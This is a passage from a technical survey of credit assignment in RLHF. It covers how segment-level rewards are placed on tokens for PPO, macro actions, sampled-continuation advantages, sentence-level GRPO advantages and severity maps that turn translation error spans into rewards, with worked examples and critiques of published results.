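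A similar problem affects the theory behind another way of spreading rewards. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide a whole-response score among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how heavily its last layer draws on each token. They argue that this leaves the best policy unchanged because it is a case of potential-based shaping. In potential-based shaping, a function $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, here the text so far, and each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns an extra reward of

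$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The extra rewards mostly cancel when added up, so the policy gains nothing by seeking them. However, the $\Phi$ that Chan and colleagues use contains the score and attention weights of the finished response, which the text so far doesn't determine when the policy samples its tokens at random. They mention taking expectations over the possible endings, but they compute the rewards from the single ending the policy wrote. Their proof therefore doesn't show that an even split is safe in PPO.

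*RED* (2024) avoids this problem with a redistribution that gives each token the change in the reward model's score when that token is added to the text. This change depends only on text the policy has already written. *RED* also argues that direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, is compatible with any redistribution that keeps the total reward the same. That makes sense for a loss that contains only totals, but PPO's advantages depend on where the rewards are placed, so redistributions with the same total can produce different advantages.

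The distortion from an even split may be small in practice, because it affects only rewards within the current segment and the segments are short. Chan and colleagues also report faster and more stable training with their spread rewards, despite the gap in the theory.

### What a trained value model changes

The advantages in the table above are large because the value model predicted zero reward. If it had correctly predicted a reward of 2 from the start, every advantage would be zero under both last-token placement and an even split.

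Suppose instead that the value model estimates the segment reward at 1 until the policy writes the third token, a well-chosen word, and then correctly estimates it at 2. With last-token placement, its predictions before each of the four tokens are 1, 1, 1 and 2. With an even split, each prediction includes only the shares of the reward not yet given, so the predictions are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Placement | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
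|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Even split | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0 | 0.94, 0.73, 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0 |

With last-token placement, the value model can locate the good word, and at $\lambda = 0$ that word gets all the credit. With an even split, it gets only half. The first two tokens get 0.25 each, even at $\lambda = 0$, because a word the policy hadn't yet written made their shares higher than predicted. So a good value model makes last-token placement more precise but can't do the same for an even split.

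With a poor value model, both placements give results closer to those in the earlier table. This is probably the case early in training, before the model has learned to predict rewards.

### What the ablation found

Yin and colleagues trained Phi3-mini with each placement and kept the position-aware normalizer in all three runs. The table adds their whole-response baseline.

| Placement | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) | Length (tokens) | MT-Bench |
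|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 25.98 | 34.53 | 2,666 | 39.1 | 675 | 7.45 |
| Repeated | 26.34 | 23.48 | 1,795 | 23.0 | 512 | 7.42 |
| Even split | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 593 | 7.65 |
| Whole-response reward | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 623 | 7.46 |

The even split leads by about 5 points on the length-controlled win rate. Both alternatives score slightly below ordinary RLHF, so the segment method needed both the even split and the normalizer to beat ordinary RLHF on this measure.

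On Arena-Hard, however, last-token placement leads with 39.1%, the highest Arena-Hard score in any of the paper's tables. Its answers were about 14% longer than those of the even split, and this win rate isn't corrected for length, so some of the lead may be due to length. Some may also be due to chance, because the lead is 5 points and the difference between two such win rates on 500 queries has a sampling error of roughly 3 points.

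Last-token placement and the even split have the same AlpacaEval win rate, to two decimal places, before the length correction. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, since two policies rarely match that closely over 805 prompts. The even split leads only after the correction, which penalizes the last-token policy's longer answers. The ablation is therefore good evidence that placement affects length, but much weaker evidence that an even split produces better answers. Repetition has the lowest score on three of the four quality measures in the table. On the fourth, the length-controlled score, it beats last-token placement by too little to mean much.

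### Do zeros dilute a penalty?

Yin and colleagues attribute the differences in length to how each method handles very negative segment rewards. Long responses from PPO training typically contained some of these, which should teach the policy to write shorter responses. They think last-token placement dilutes these penalties with zeros, repeating the reward on every token amplifies them too much, and an even split gets the scale right because it divides by the segment's length.

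Repeating a segment's reward on every token turns a reward of −2 in a 15-token segment into a total of −30, and the policy may learn to avoid the loss by writing less. The value model may also fall behind these larger totals, because the published settings discourage it from moving any prediction by more than 0.25 per round of sampling. At that rate, a prediction would take 60 rounds to go from 0 to 15.

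The explanation doesn't work as stated for last-token placement. Last-token placement and an even split give the 15-token segment the same total reward, −2, and the same average per token, −2/15, so the zeros don't reduce the penalty. At $\lambda = 1$ and with the value model at zero, text before the segment gets the same −2 either way. Within the segment, last-token placement gives every token the full −2, while the even split gives the later tokens much less, so if anything, the even split dilutes the penalty.

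At $\lambda = 0.95$, the penalty's effect on earlier tokens shrinks with distance, and the even split moves part of the penalty closer to the text before the segment. For a 15-token segment, the shares of the penalty are as follows.

| | Last token | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Average share for tokens inside the segment | 72% | 43% |
| Share for the token just before the segment | 46% | 68% |

If the decision that leads to a bad segment comes before the segment, as when the policy starts another list item, the even split punishes that decision more. This could explain the shorter answers and may be closer to what Yin and colleagues had in mind. But the effect depends on $\lambda$ and disappears at $\lambda = 1$, and their table of settings doesn't list $\lambda$. An even split also gives earlier decisions more credit for positive rewards, so the net effect on length depends on the rewards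 for later segments.

A simple test would be to repeat the last-token and even-split runs with $\lambda = 1$. If last-token placement still produced much longer answers, decay with distance couldn't be the reason. The distorted credit within segments, the value model's learning, or random variation between runs would then be more likely explanations.

### The order of operations

The algorithm that Yin and colleagues publish translates into the following steps for each round of training.

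1. **Sample.** The policy writes one response to each of 1,024 prompts, at temperature 1 and with at most 1,024 tokens.
2. **Segment.** The entropy rule cuts each response, and the program records where each segment ends and its relative position.
3. **Score.** The reward model gives each segment a score.
4. **Normalize.** The program applies the position-aware normalizer to each score.
5. **Place.** It divides each normalized reward by the segment's length and writes the result on every token of the segment.
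6. **Subtract the KL penalty.** The program does this separately for each token.
7. **Compute advantages.** GAE computes them from the token rewards, and PPO updates the policy and the value model.

The program subtracts the KL penalty after placing segment rewards on tokens because the penalty is already computed per token. If the program subtracted it earlier, normalization would rescale the penalty, and splitting each segment's reward among its tokens would spread the penalty over the wrong tokens.

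Existing PPO code needs few changes to use segment rewards. In OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.models.utils*, a function clips the whole-response score, adds it to the last valid token and subtracts a KL penalty from every token. A segment version can replace the single score with a reward for each token and keep the KL penalty as it is. If it clips rewards, it should do so before dividing each segment's reward among its tokens. With a limit of 3, a segment reward of 10 would be clipped to 3, but if it were first divided equally among 20 tokens, each would receive 0.5 and none would be clipped.

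Yin and colleagues built their code on OpenRLHF, an open-source framework, and mostly kept its default settings. They released the code as DenseRewardRLHF-PPO, the repository named in yyqoni's Hugging Face model card for a related model.

| Setting | Published value |
|---|---|
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.01 |
| Policy clipping $\epsilon$ | 0.2 |
| Value clipping | 0.25 (0.2 for whole-response rewards) |
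| Learning rate of the policy | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Learning rate of the value model | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Batch size for updates | 128 |
| Passes through the prompts | 2 for the Phi models, 1 for Llama-3-8B |

Value clipping removes most of the training signal that would move a value prediction more than a set limit from what it was when the policy generated the response. The segment method uses a looser limit for its dense rewards, which is a small additional difference from its whole-response baseline.

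With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty on a token that has become twice as likely as under the frozen model is only about 0.007. Splitting a normalized reward of 1 evenly over 15 tokens gives each about 0.067, so the penalty is about 10% of the token's reward. It would be less than 1% if every token received the full reward.

### Checks that catch misplaced rewards

RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* warns that the hardest bugs in this kind of training are silent mistakes such as wrong masking, not errors in the mathematics. CZH-THU gives an example in the GitHub issue *Compute_rewards in PPO*. The code put a score of 2.5 one position late, on the prediction of a padding token after the end of the response, which the policy loss ignores. The printed numbers show that GAE still carried the score back to the real tokens, although CZH-THU concluded that it never reached the policy. The last real token got an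 advantage of 0.95 instead of the roughly 1.00 it would have got with the reward in the right place, an error small enough that it could easily go unnoticed. With segment rewards, the same shift would put each segment's reward on the first token of the next segment, which did not contribute to it.

A test with two segments of different lengths exposes most such errors. Suppose the first segment has three tokens and a reward of 3, the second has two tokens and a reward of 10, and $\beta$ is 0.

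| Even-split code | Token rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 13 |
| Boundary one token late | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 10 | 13 |
| All rewards one token late | 0, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 8 |
| Full reward also left on the last token | 1, 1, 4, 5, 15 | 26 |
| Full reward repeated | 3, 3, 3, 10, 10 | 29 |

Comparing totals catches the last three errors but misses the wrong boundary, so the test has to compare the reward on every token. It is easy to double the reward, as in the fourth row, when adding a split to code that already puts a score at the end. Chan and colleagues' first formula also counts the score twice. They replace it with a weighted average of the spread reward and the final one, which keeps the total constant.

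A few more checks cover the remaining steps.

- **Advantages.** Feed the four-token segment with a reward of 2 into the advantage function, with all value predictions at zero. The output should match the table of advantages above, at both values of $\lambda$.
- **Extreme cutoffs.** With a cutoff of 1,000, each response is one segment, and last-token placement should give the same token rewards as ordinary PPO code if both use the same score. With every token in a segment of its own, all three placements should give identical results.
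- **Padding.** Process a short response alone and then in a batch with a much longer one. Its token rewards and advantages should not change.
- **KL penalty.** Before the first update, the policy and the frozen model are identical, so the penalty should be zero apart from rounding. This is easier to check if the code keeps the parts separate, as PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.get rewards ppo* does by returning the total reward, the divergence and the scaled penalty.
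- **Entropy alignment.** A language model's output at one position is its prediction for the next token. If the code assigns the entropy to the wrong one of the two, every cut comes a token early. At a cutoff of 1.75, the earlier example would become "The bristlecone / pine lives longest" instead of "The / bristlecone pine / lives longest". Rewards would still add up correctly, so this check needs a sentence whose boundaries someone has worked out by hand.

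## Using the segment as the unit of the policy update

PPO treats every token as a separate action, so a segment's reward has to be assigned to particular tokens. This isn't necessary if the whole segment counts as one action, because the algorithm then computes a single advantage and applies it to every token in the segment. Splitting the reward evenly could penalize a segment's last token even when that token's net effect on the rewards was +1. With one advantage per segment, the last token is correctly credited with +1, although the tokens before it get the same credit.

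GAE works as before, except that its steps are segments. The reward $R_k$ at step $k$ is the reward of segment $k$ minus the KL penalties of its tokens.

### One ratio or three

PPO also needs a probability ratio for each segment, which is the product of the segment's token ratios, $\rho_k = \prod_{t \in S_k} \rho_t$. PPO clips this joint ratio. The table shows a three-token segment with a positive advantage and $\epsilon = 0.2$, so the ratio is clipped at 1.2.

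| Token ratios | Effect of clipping each token | Joint ratio | Effect of clipping the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15, 1.10, 1.05 | All three keep learning | 1.33 | All three stop |
| 1.50, 0.80, 0.90 | The first stops | 1.08 | All three keep learning |

In the first row, three modest changes in token probability combine into a large change in the probability of the segment. In the second, two falls offset a large rise in one token's probability, so a limit on the joint ratio does not stop that rise from continuing.

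A fixed limit is also stricter for longer segments. If every token becomes 2% more likely, the joint ratio is 1.06 for three tokens but 1.22 for ten, which is over the limit. At the segment lengths that worked best for Yin and colleagues, a joint ratio would need a wider limit. The limit could instead apply to the geometric mean of the token ratios (1.10 in the first row), which doesn't grow with length.

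Whether the policy update treats tokens or segments as actions doesn't matter if each batch is used for only one update, because the probability ratios between the new and old policies are then all 1 and the two gradients are identical. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu et al., 2026) uses each batch for one update, so giving each token its sentence's advantage is the same as treating the sentence as one action.

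### Macro actions

Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, keep an ordinary reward model that scores the whole response and change only the action. They call a group of tokens a macro action and test four rules for ending one:

- after a fixed number of tokens, usually 5;
- after a random number of tokens, drawn from 2, 3, 5 and 10;
- at the end of a phrase, which a parser finds by descending the syntax tree until a branch has about five tokens or fewer;
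- when the next token would raise the perplexity of the text, a measure of how surprising its tokens are on average.

The perplexity rule resembles the entropy cutoff, but it depends on how surprising the chosen token was rather than how uncertain the model was before choosing it.

The value model still makes one prediction per token, and Chai and colleagues average these predictions over the macro action. This is questionable because later predictions already reflect the macro action's first tokens. Suppose the predictions before five tokens are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1 because the first token was a good choice, and the next macro action has a value of 1. The average is 0.8, so the prediction error is only 0.2. Using only the prediction before the first token would give an error of 1. Chai and colleagues also tried the last prediction alone and a weighting that favored later tokens, but neither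 avoids the problem. The plain average gave the highest reward scores of the three.

The paper's experiments trained Gemma models to summarize Reddit posts, hold helpful and harmless conversations, and answer questions. On summaries, the 2-billion-parameter model trained with macro actions needed about 1,700 updates to reach the reward score that ordinary PPO reached after 3,700. The overall reported speedup was 1.7 to 2 times. The table gives the win rates of macro actions against ordinary PPO on 50 prompts.

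| Task and model size | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, macro actions | Win rate, GPT-4 (%) | Win rate, people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2B | 0.84 | 1.41 | 78 | 74 |
| Summaries, 7B | 1.90 | 2.47 | 86 | 69 |
| Conversations, 2B | 1.31 | 1.55 | 58 | 52 |
| Conversations, 7B | 1.05 | 1.24 | 72 | 56 |

The summaries clearly improved, but the paper's headline gain of 30% means little because it divides a change in reward score by the score itself, and the score's zero point is arbitrary. The human results for conversations are close to an even split unless there were many ties, and 50 prompts are too few to detect a small difference. In question answering, the reward scores barely moved, and Chai and colleagues had to stop training early because the policy had begun to raise its score by repeating tokens. In programming, where compilers and unit tests supply the reward, the share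 of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved on the first attempt rose from 7.0% to 9.5%.

Part of the speedup may come from $\lambda$. The preferred summaries in the dataset average 35 tokens. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and token actions, a prediction error at the end of such a summary keeps about 17% of its weight at the first token. With five-token actions, the summary has seven steps, so the error keeps about 74%. Ordinary PPO would keep about 71% with $\lambda = 0.99$, but the published settings use 0.95 for both methods. Running ordinary PPO with 0.99 would show how much the grouping itself contributes.

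It is also unclear whether the experiments used a joint ratio. The paper's formula has one, but its printed code clips each token's ratio separately and shares only the advantage.

The rule for ending a macro action made little difference. On summaries, five-token groups and parsed phrases each won 78% of comparisons against PPO, and the perplexity rule won 72%. Parsed phrases did slightly better on conversations, at 62% against 58%. This fits the results of Gong and colleagues, whose method also used segments only to compute advantages and still worked with very different cutoffs.

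Segment size mattered more. Treating the whole summary as one action gave the highest reward score, but summaries from five-token actions did better when GPT-4 judged them. One printed example may explain the difference. In it, the whole-summary policy summarized a post about an overweight cat in a run-on sentence that repeated most of the post and wrongly gave the owner's two cats the same age and weight.

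### Segment advantages from sampled continuations

Macro actions still depend on a value model. Segment Policy Optimization (Guo et al., NeurIPS 2025) estimates values by sampling instead. In the version for short solutions, the policy generates nine continuations from each segment boundary. If three of nine are correct from the start of a segment and seven of nine from its end, the segment's estimated advantage is $7/9 - 3/9 \approx 0.44$. With only nine samples per boundary, the standard error is about 0.21.

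A response with four segments needs 9 continuations from the prompt and 27 from its three inner boundaries, and the method discards them after counting the correct ones. For long solutions, Guo and colleagues build a tree instead. The policy generates six versions of the first segment, six continuations of each, and six endings for each continuation, which makes 216 complete responses. A segment's value is the average result of the responses that contain it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of all six segments that share its starting point.

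All of these segments can serve as training examples. Because the responses share their openings, the first two levels take 25,200 tokens at 600 tokens per segment, whereas 216 separate responses would need 259,200 to cover the same length. Guo and colleagues spread the 216 responses over eight rounds of training to avoid overfitting to a few questions.

The method's best-known results are in mathematical reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with it reached 56.7%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. But the method also updates only on tokens to which the policy had given a probability below 0.9, and this restriction improves GRPO too.

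| | Update every token (%) | Update only less probable tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| Segment advantages | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Segment advantages add 9.3 points when the update covers every token, but only 3.1 when it skips the near-certain ones. A practitioner who already uses GRPO could get most of the gain just by skipping those tokens, without additional sampling.

The gains on MATH500 also shrink as the token limit rises. At a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the tree version scored 73.6% and GRPO scored 62.0%. At about 4,000 tokens the scores were 82.8% and 75.2%, and at 32,000 they were 84.8% and 84.0%. Segment advantages apparently improved the model's ability to reach answers in fewer tokens more than its ability to solve harder problems.

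Guo and colleagues leave RLHF to future work. Their method suits RLHF in one way, because every continuation ends in a complete response, which is what an ordinary reward model learns to score. However, they justify using few samples by noting that a right-or-wrong reward has a variance of at most 0.25. Reward-model scores have no such limit, so reliable estimates might require more continuations, and the reward model would have to score each one.

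*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the method as a baseline with a smaller tree, which has two branches at each of three levels and so needs only eight complete responses per group. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) samples a group of continuations from one chosen point, compares their final results and updates only the tokens after that point.

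### Segment rewards without a value model

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, can use segment rewards directly. The advantage of segment $k$ in response $i$ is the sum of the rewards still to come, minus a baseline:

$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \sum_{j \ge k} R_{i,j} - b_{i,k}$$

The sentence-level method of Qiu and colleagues gives its learned preference rewards to a policy in much the same way. Choosing a baseline for each sentence is difficult. GRPO can compare complete responses because they all start from the same prompt. But by the third sentence, one response may be discussing an exception while another has already ended, so a sentence has no obvious counterpart in the other responses.

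An exact comparison is possible only where responses share their opening. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that ordinary GRPO makes this comparison implicitly, because a shared opening in effect gets the average reward of the responses that begin with it. But free-text responses usually diverge within a few words. With agents, it is sometimes possible to compare actions taken in identical situations, but *SPADER* (2026) finds this too brittle when search results vary, and compares actions by step number instead.

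Other methods do not use an exact counterpart. Suppose a checker scores a sentence 1 if the sources support it and 0 if they contradict it. Answer A has three sentences, scored 1, 0 and 1, and answer B has two, scored 0 and 1.

| Method | Advantages in A | Advantages in B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the share of supported sentences | +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| GRPO with signs corrected by sentence | +1, −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
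| Sum of normalized rewards still to come | +0.41, −0.41, +0.82 | −0.41, +0.82 |
| Each sentence against all sentences | +0.82, −1.22, +0.82 | −1.22, +0.82 |
| Each sentence against the same position | +1, −1, 0 | −1, +1 |

Ordinary GRPO rewards A's false sentence and penalizes B's true one, since all tokens of a response share one advantage.

The second row follows *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), which reverses the sign of the response's advantage on sentences where that sign conflicts with the sentence's verdict. This is an easy change to existing code, but the size of each update still depends on the whole response. If all responses in a group have the same reward, the advantage is zero and reversing it does nothing.

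*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, applied the third row's method to steps in mathematics. The method normalizes all step rewards in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the rewards still to come. A's first sentence gets less credit than its last because its sum includes the penalty for the false sentence in between. This is appropriate only if the first sentence led to the error. Early tokens in a long response also have more rewards to sum, so they tend to get larger updates.

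### Comparing sentences with sentences

Pham and colleagues use the method in the fourth row for answers based on retrieved documents. Ordinary GRPO had failed when they rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the documents supported. The share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14.

Their method gives a sentence credit only if the policy didn't copy it, the question alone doesn't already establish it, and the documents support it. If the checker's probability of support is $p$ and its threshold is $\kappa$, the credit is

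$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln \kappa}\right)$$

which is 0 at the threshold and 1 when the checker is certain. The algorithm then subtracts the average credit of all sentences in the group and divides by their standard deviation. A sentence that fails any test always gets the lowest advantage in its group.

Pham and colleagues tested four models on five sets of questions. At the median, the error rate among sentences that the policy wrote itself fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two language-model judges rated the complete answers about as highly as the starting model's, and rated every baseline lower.

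Sentence advantages alone didn't achieve this, because a finer unit of update can't correct a reward that favors the wrong behavior. A baseline that compared sentences but left out the tests for copying and empty statements still led to more copying, shorter answers or emptier ones in nearly every setting. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found a similar weakness in other factuality rewards, which favored length, format or brevity over factuality.

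The method also doesn't account for how a sentence affects the rest of the response, because each advantage depends only on the sentence's own credit. A transition such as "There are two reasons for this" will probably fail one of the tests, so training discourages it even if it makes the answer easier to follow. Because the token that ends the response gets an advantage of zero, the policy gets no direct signal about when to stop.

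BALTO, the token-level method of Li and colleagues, avoids comparisons between responses by balancing rewards and penalties within each one. This is useful when most responses to a prompt contain an error. In their test on financial questions, groups in which at least five of eight responses had a hallucination accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations. A pass-or-fail reward per response gives little information for comparing the responses in such a group, and none if all eight fail.

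### When the parts do line up

Comparing segments by position makes sense when the prompt fixes the parts of the response. *SD-GRPO* prompts the model for one numbered description per image panel and compares each description only with others of the same panel. This improved a text-similarity score by 1.2 to 2.8 points over GRPO, with larger gains for more panels. For captions of scientific figures, whose parts depend on one another, an equal mix of the segment and whole-response advantages did better than either alone. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) likewise normalizes the reward of each named part of a solution separately.

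Such structure is rare in ordinary conversation, but a project team can sometimes create it by asking for fixed headings. Unlike a free-form answer, a medical summary with separate sections for history, findings and treatment would allow this kind of comparison.

### Choosing a design

The designs differ most in what they need besides the policy and in how much text the policy has to generate.

| Design | What it needs | Sampling in published runs |
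|---|---|---|
| Macro actions in PPO | Value model and whole-response reward | No more than ordinary PPO |
| Separate continuations | A reliable score for finished responses | 9 continuations per segment boundary |
| Tree of continuations | A reliable score for finished responses | 8 to 216 complete responses per prompt |
| Sentence advantages in GRPO | A checker or reward model for sentences | 8 responses per prompt |

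Macro actions are the easiest method to try for a team that already runs PPO with a whole-response reward. They would also suit the segment rewards of Yin and colleagues, since each normalized reward could become $R_k$ without being split among tokens. However, all three reward placements in that paper's ablation used token-level PPO.

Sampled continuations are a better choice when a program can check the final answer and the value model is poor. They are hard to justify for long conversational responses, where the scores are noisier and each continuation takes hundreds of tokens. Sentence advantages work best when a checker can judge a sentence mostly by itself, as with factual support. For qualities that build up across a response, such as the order of an argument, later rewards matter, so it is worth adding a value model or a share of the whole-response advantage.

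## Turning translation error spans into rewards

Machine translation suits span rewards unusually well because professional translators have marked errors in translations for years, and researchers have trained programs to reproduce their marks. The marks also record how serious each error is, so anyone who turns them into rewards has to decide how much to penalize minor and major errors.

### MQM and xCOMET

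In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework (MQM), a translator highlights each error, gives it a category such as accuracy or fluency, and rates it minor, major or critical. A formula then turns the marks into a score. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses a version that deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error. The deduction doesn't depend on how many words the error covers.

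Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *XCOMET*, trained a model to predict these marks. xCOMET comes in two sizes, with 3.5 billion and 10.7 billion parameters, and works as follows:

1. The model reads the translation together with the source sentence, a human reference translation, or both. If there is a reference, it makes all three passes.
2. In each pass, one output layer predicts a score for the sentence. Another gives each token a probability of being correct or of belonging to a minor, major or critical error.
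3. The program averages the token probabilities over the passes and chooses a label for each token.
4. Adjacent tokens with error labels form one span, which takes the most severe label found in it.

The program then counts the spans of each severity and computes a penalty $e$ and a score:

$$e = c_{\text{minor}} + 5\,c_{\text{major}} + 10\,c_{\text{critical}}, \qquad \text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{25-e}{25}\right)$$

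One minor and one major error give $e = 6$ and a score of 0.76, while five major errors give a score of 0. xCOMET's final sentence score is a weighted average of this error-based score, which has a weight of two ninths, and the three predicted scores, which share the remaining weight.

Guerreiro and colleagues first trained the model on about a million translations that people had scored as a whole, then on 176,000 MQM annotations. Because most words in a translation are correct, they gave each error label six to seven times the weight of a correct label. This helps the model detect rare errors, but it probably also makes the model more likely to mark correct text as wrong.

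### Early markings without severities

The first experiments used only two labels, right and wrong. Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model on its own translations by maximizing

$$\sum_i w_i \log p(\hat y_i \mid \hat y_{<i}, x)$$

where $\hat y_i$ is word $i$ of the translation and $x$ is the source sentence. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a word marked as correct and 0 for any other. No people marked anything. A program compared each translation with a human reference and marked the longest run of words that the two shared.

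On English-Spanish online shopping texts, the model scored 35.6 on BLEU (a measure of word overlap with a reference) when every word had a weight of 1. The score rose to 36.2 with the best single weight per sentence and to 38.8 with marked words. Part of the advantage of marked words must come from the references, because a marked run of words gives more information about the reference than one number does.

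Petrushkov and colleagues also deliberately added errors to the marks, and found that marking wrong words as correct hurt this method more than leaving correct words unmarked. Leaving a quarter of the correct words unmarked made no real difference to the score, which was 38.9. When they marked the same number of wrong words in their place, the score fell to 37.2.

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) then tested this with human feedback in *Correct Me If You Can*. Ten students, most of them training as translators or interpreters, marked or corrected errors in German translations of TED talks. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. The training objective was the same, except that marked words got a weight of −0.5 and all others +0.5. The negative weight makes a wrong word less likely, whereas a weight of 0 would make training ignore it.

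| Training on about 1,000 marked sentences | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.9 |
| Marks, weights 0 and 1 | 24.4 |
| Marks, weights −0.5 and 0.5 | 24.6 |
| Random marks | 24.1 |
| One weight per sentence, from the share of marked words | 24.5 |

In the last row, knowing which words were wrong added only 0.1 points, which gives reason for caution about span rewards. The students' marks were also inconsistent. Their chance-corrected agreement on how much of a sentence was wrong was only 0.20 when they marked errors, compared with 0.54 when they made corrections.

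### From a severity to a token reward

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, replaced the human marks with those of the smaller xCOMET model and trained with PPO:

1. The policy translates a sentence.
2. xCOMET finds the error spans and their severities.
3. A severity map gives every word a number. All the words of a span get the number for that span's severity, and unmarked words get the number for correct text.
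4. The program copies each word's number to all the tokens that make up the word, because xCOMET and the policy may split words differently.

For example, suppose the policy translates the German sentence "Der Arzt rief einen Krankenwagen" ("The doctor called an ambulance") as "The medic called a sick car", taking the two halves of the last word literally. xCOMET might mark "medic" as a minor error and "sick car" as a major one, which leaves three correct words. Ramos and colleagues tested five maps, including one they designed, called the custom map here. The last column assumes one token per word.

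| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | Total for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | −11 |
| Custom | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82 |
| Reversed custom | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | −13 |

The MQM total is $3 \times 0 - 1 - 2 \times 5 = -11$, and the custom total is $3 \times 8 + 4 + 2 \times 2 = 32$. The reversed maps use the same numbers in the opposite order and with the opposite sign, so correct text still gets the highest value.

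### What the maps charge for

MQM itself would deduct 6 points for the example, because "sick car" is one error, but the MQM map deducts 5 for each of its two words. If xCOMET included the article and marked "a sick car", the total would drop from −11 to −16 for the same translation. Because error boundaries are so uncertain, some of this reward is noise. Merging adjacent errors adds to the problem, since a minor error that touches a major one loses 5 points per word instead of 1.

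Penalizing each word in an error span is sometimes fairer, however. In one example from Guerreiro and colleagues, a German sentence about the decoration of a ceiling and wall became "The room was very small and the bathroom was very small." xCOMET marked all eleven words as a single critical error. The formula deducts 10 points for that error and leaves a score of 0.6, which is much too high. Under the MQM map, the penalty for the same span is 275.

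Copying a word's score to each of its tokens also gives more weight to words with more tokens. If the policy's tokenizer splits "medic" in two, the MQM total becomes −12 and the custom total 36. Under the custom map, a correct three-token word gets 24 while a common one-token synonym gets 8, which rewards the policy for choosing rare words. Giving each error span a single penalty and dividing it among the span's tokens, as Yin and colleagues do with segment rewards, would remove both effects for errors, but the scores of correct words would need to be divided in the same way.

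The custom map also assigns only positive rewards, so any extra word raises the total, and even a word in a critical error adds 1. The next table compares a correct translation with one that adds an invented detail, which xCOMET marks as a major error, and with one that stops early.

| Translation | MQM | Binary | Custom | Reversed MQM | Reversed custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor called an ambulance | 0 | 5 | 40 | 125 | −5 |
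| The doctor called an ambulance last night | −10 | 3 | 44 | 127 | −13 |
| The doctor called | 0 | 3 | 24 | 75 | −3 |

The custom map gives the translation with the invented "last night" a higher total reward than the correct translation. Ramos and colleagues write that PPO's clipping helps limit this length bias. But clipping applies to the update and doesn't change the rewards, so it slows the growth in length without removing the cause. Their discount of 0.99 per token helps somewhat, because a reward 69 tokens away counts only half as much. The policy trained with the custom map had the best BLEU score of the five, which would be unlikely if it had padded its translations heavily. Translating a single sentence also leaves less room for padding than answering an open question.

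### Missing words

The translation "The doctor called" leaves out the ambulance, although every word in it is correct. xCOMET labels only words of the translation, so it can mark this omission only by labeling a neighboring word. The students in the 2020 study had the same difficulty and asked for a way to mark missing text. Almaghout's annotators could mark omitted words in the source sentence, but a reward computed from labels on the translation can't use those marks.

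In the table, the MQM map gives both the incomplete and the correct translation 0. An empty translation would also get 0, the highest total this map allows. The reversed custom map scores the incomplete translation higher than the correct one. Under the custom map, leaving out "an ambulance" loses 16 points, so the feature that encourages padding also discourages omissions. Of the five maps, only the binary map ranks the correct translation first.

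A more deliberate solution would be to detect source content missing from the translation and apply a penalty at the end of the translation. The penalty would be only as reliable as the detector, and omissions are among the hardest errors to detect.

### The comparison of maps

Ramos and colleagues compared the maps on English-French translation of TED talks, using NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on human translations and then trained it with each map. COMET22 is an older metric related to xCOMET that gives only a sentence score, and chrF measures the overlap of short character sequences between a translation and a reference.

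| Training | COMET22 | xCOMET | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 86.01 | 91.07 | 45.63 | 67.59 |
| Custom map | 87.17 | 92.17 | 46.58 | 60.07 |
| MQM map | 85.97 | 91.01 | 45.68 | 60.67 |
| Reversed custom map | 85.90 | 91.33 | 45.89 | 60.10 |
| Binary map | 85.87 | 90.90 | 45.44 | 60.43 |
| Reversed MQM map | 82.20 | 84.58 | 41.47 | 59.74 |

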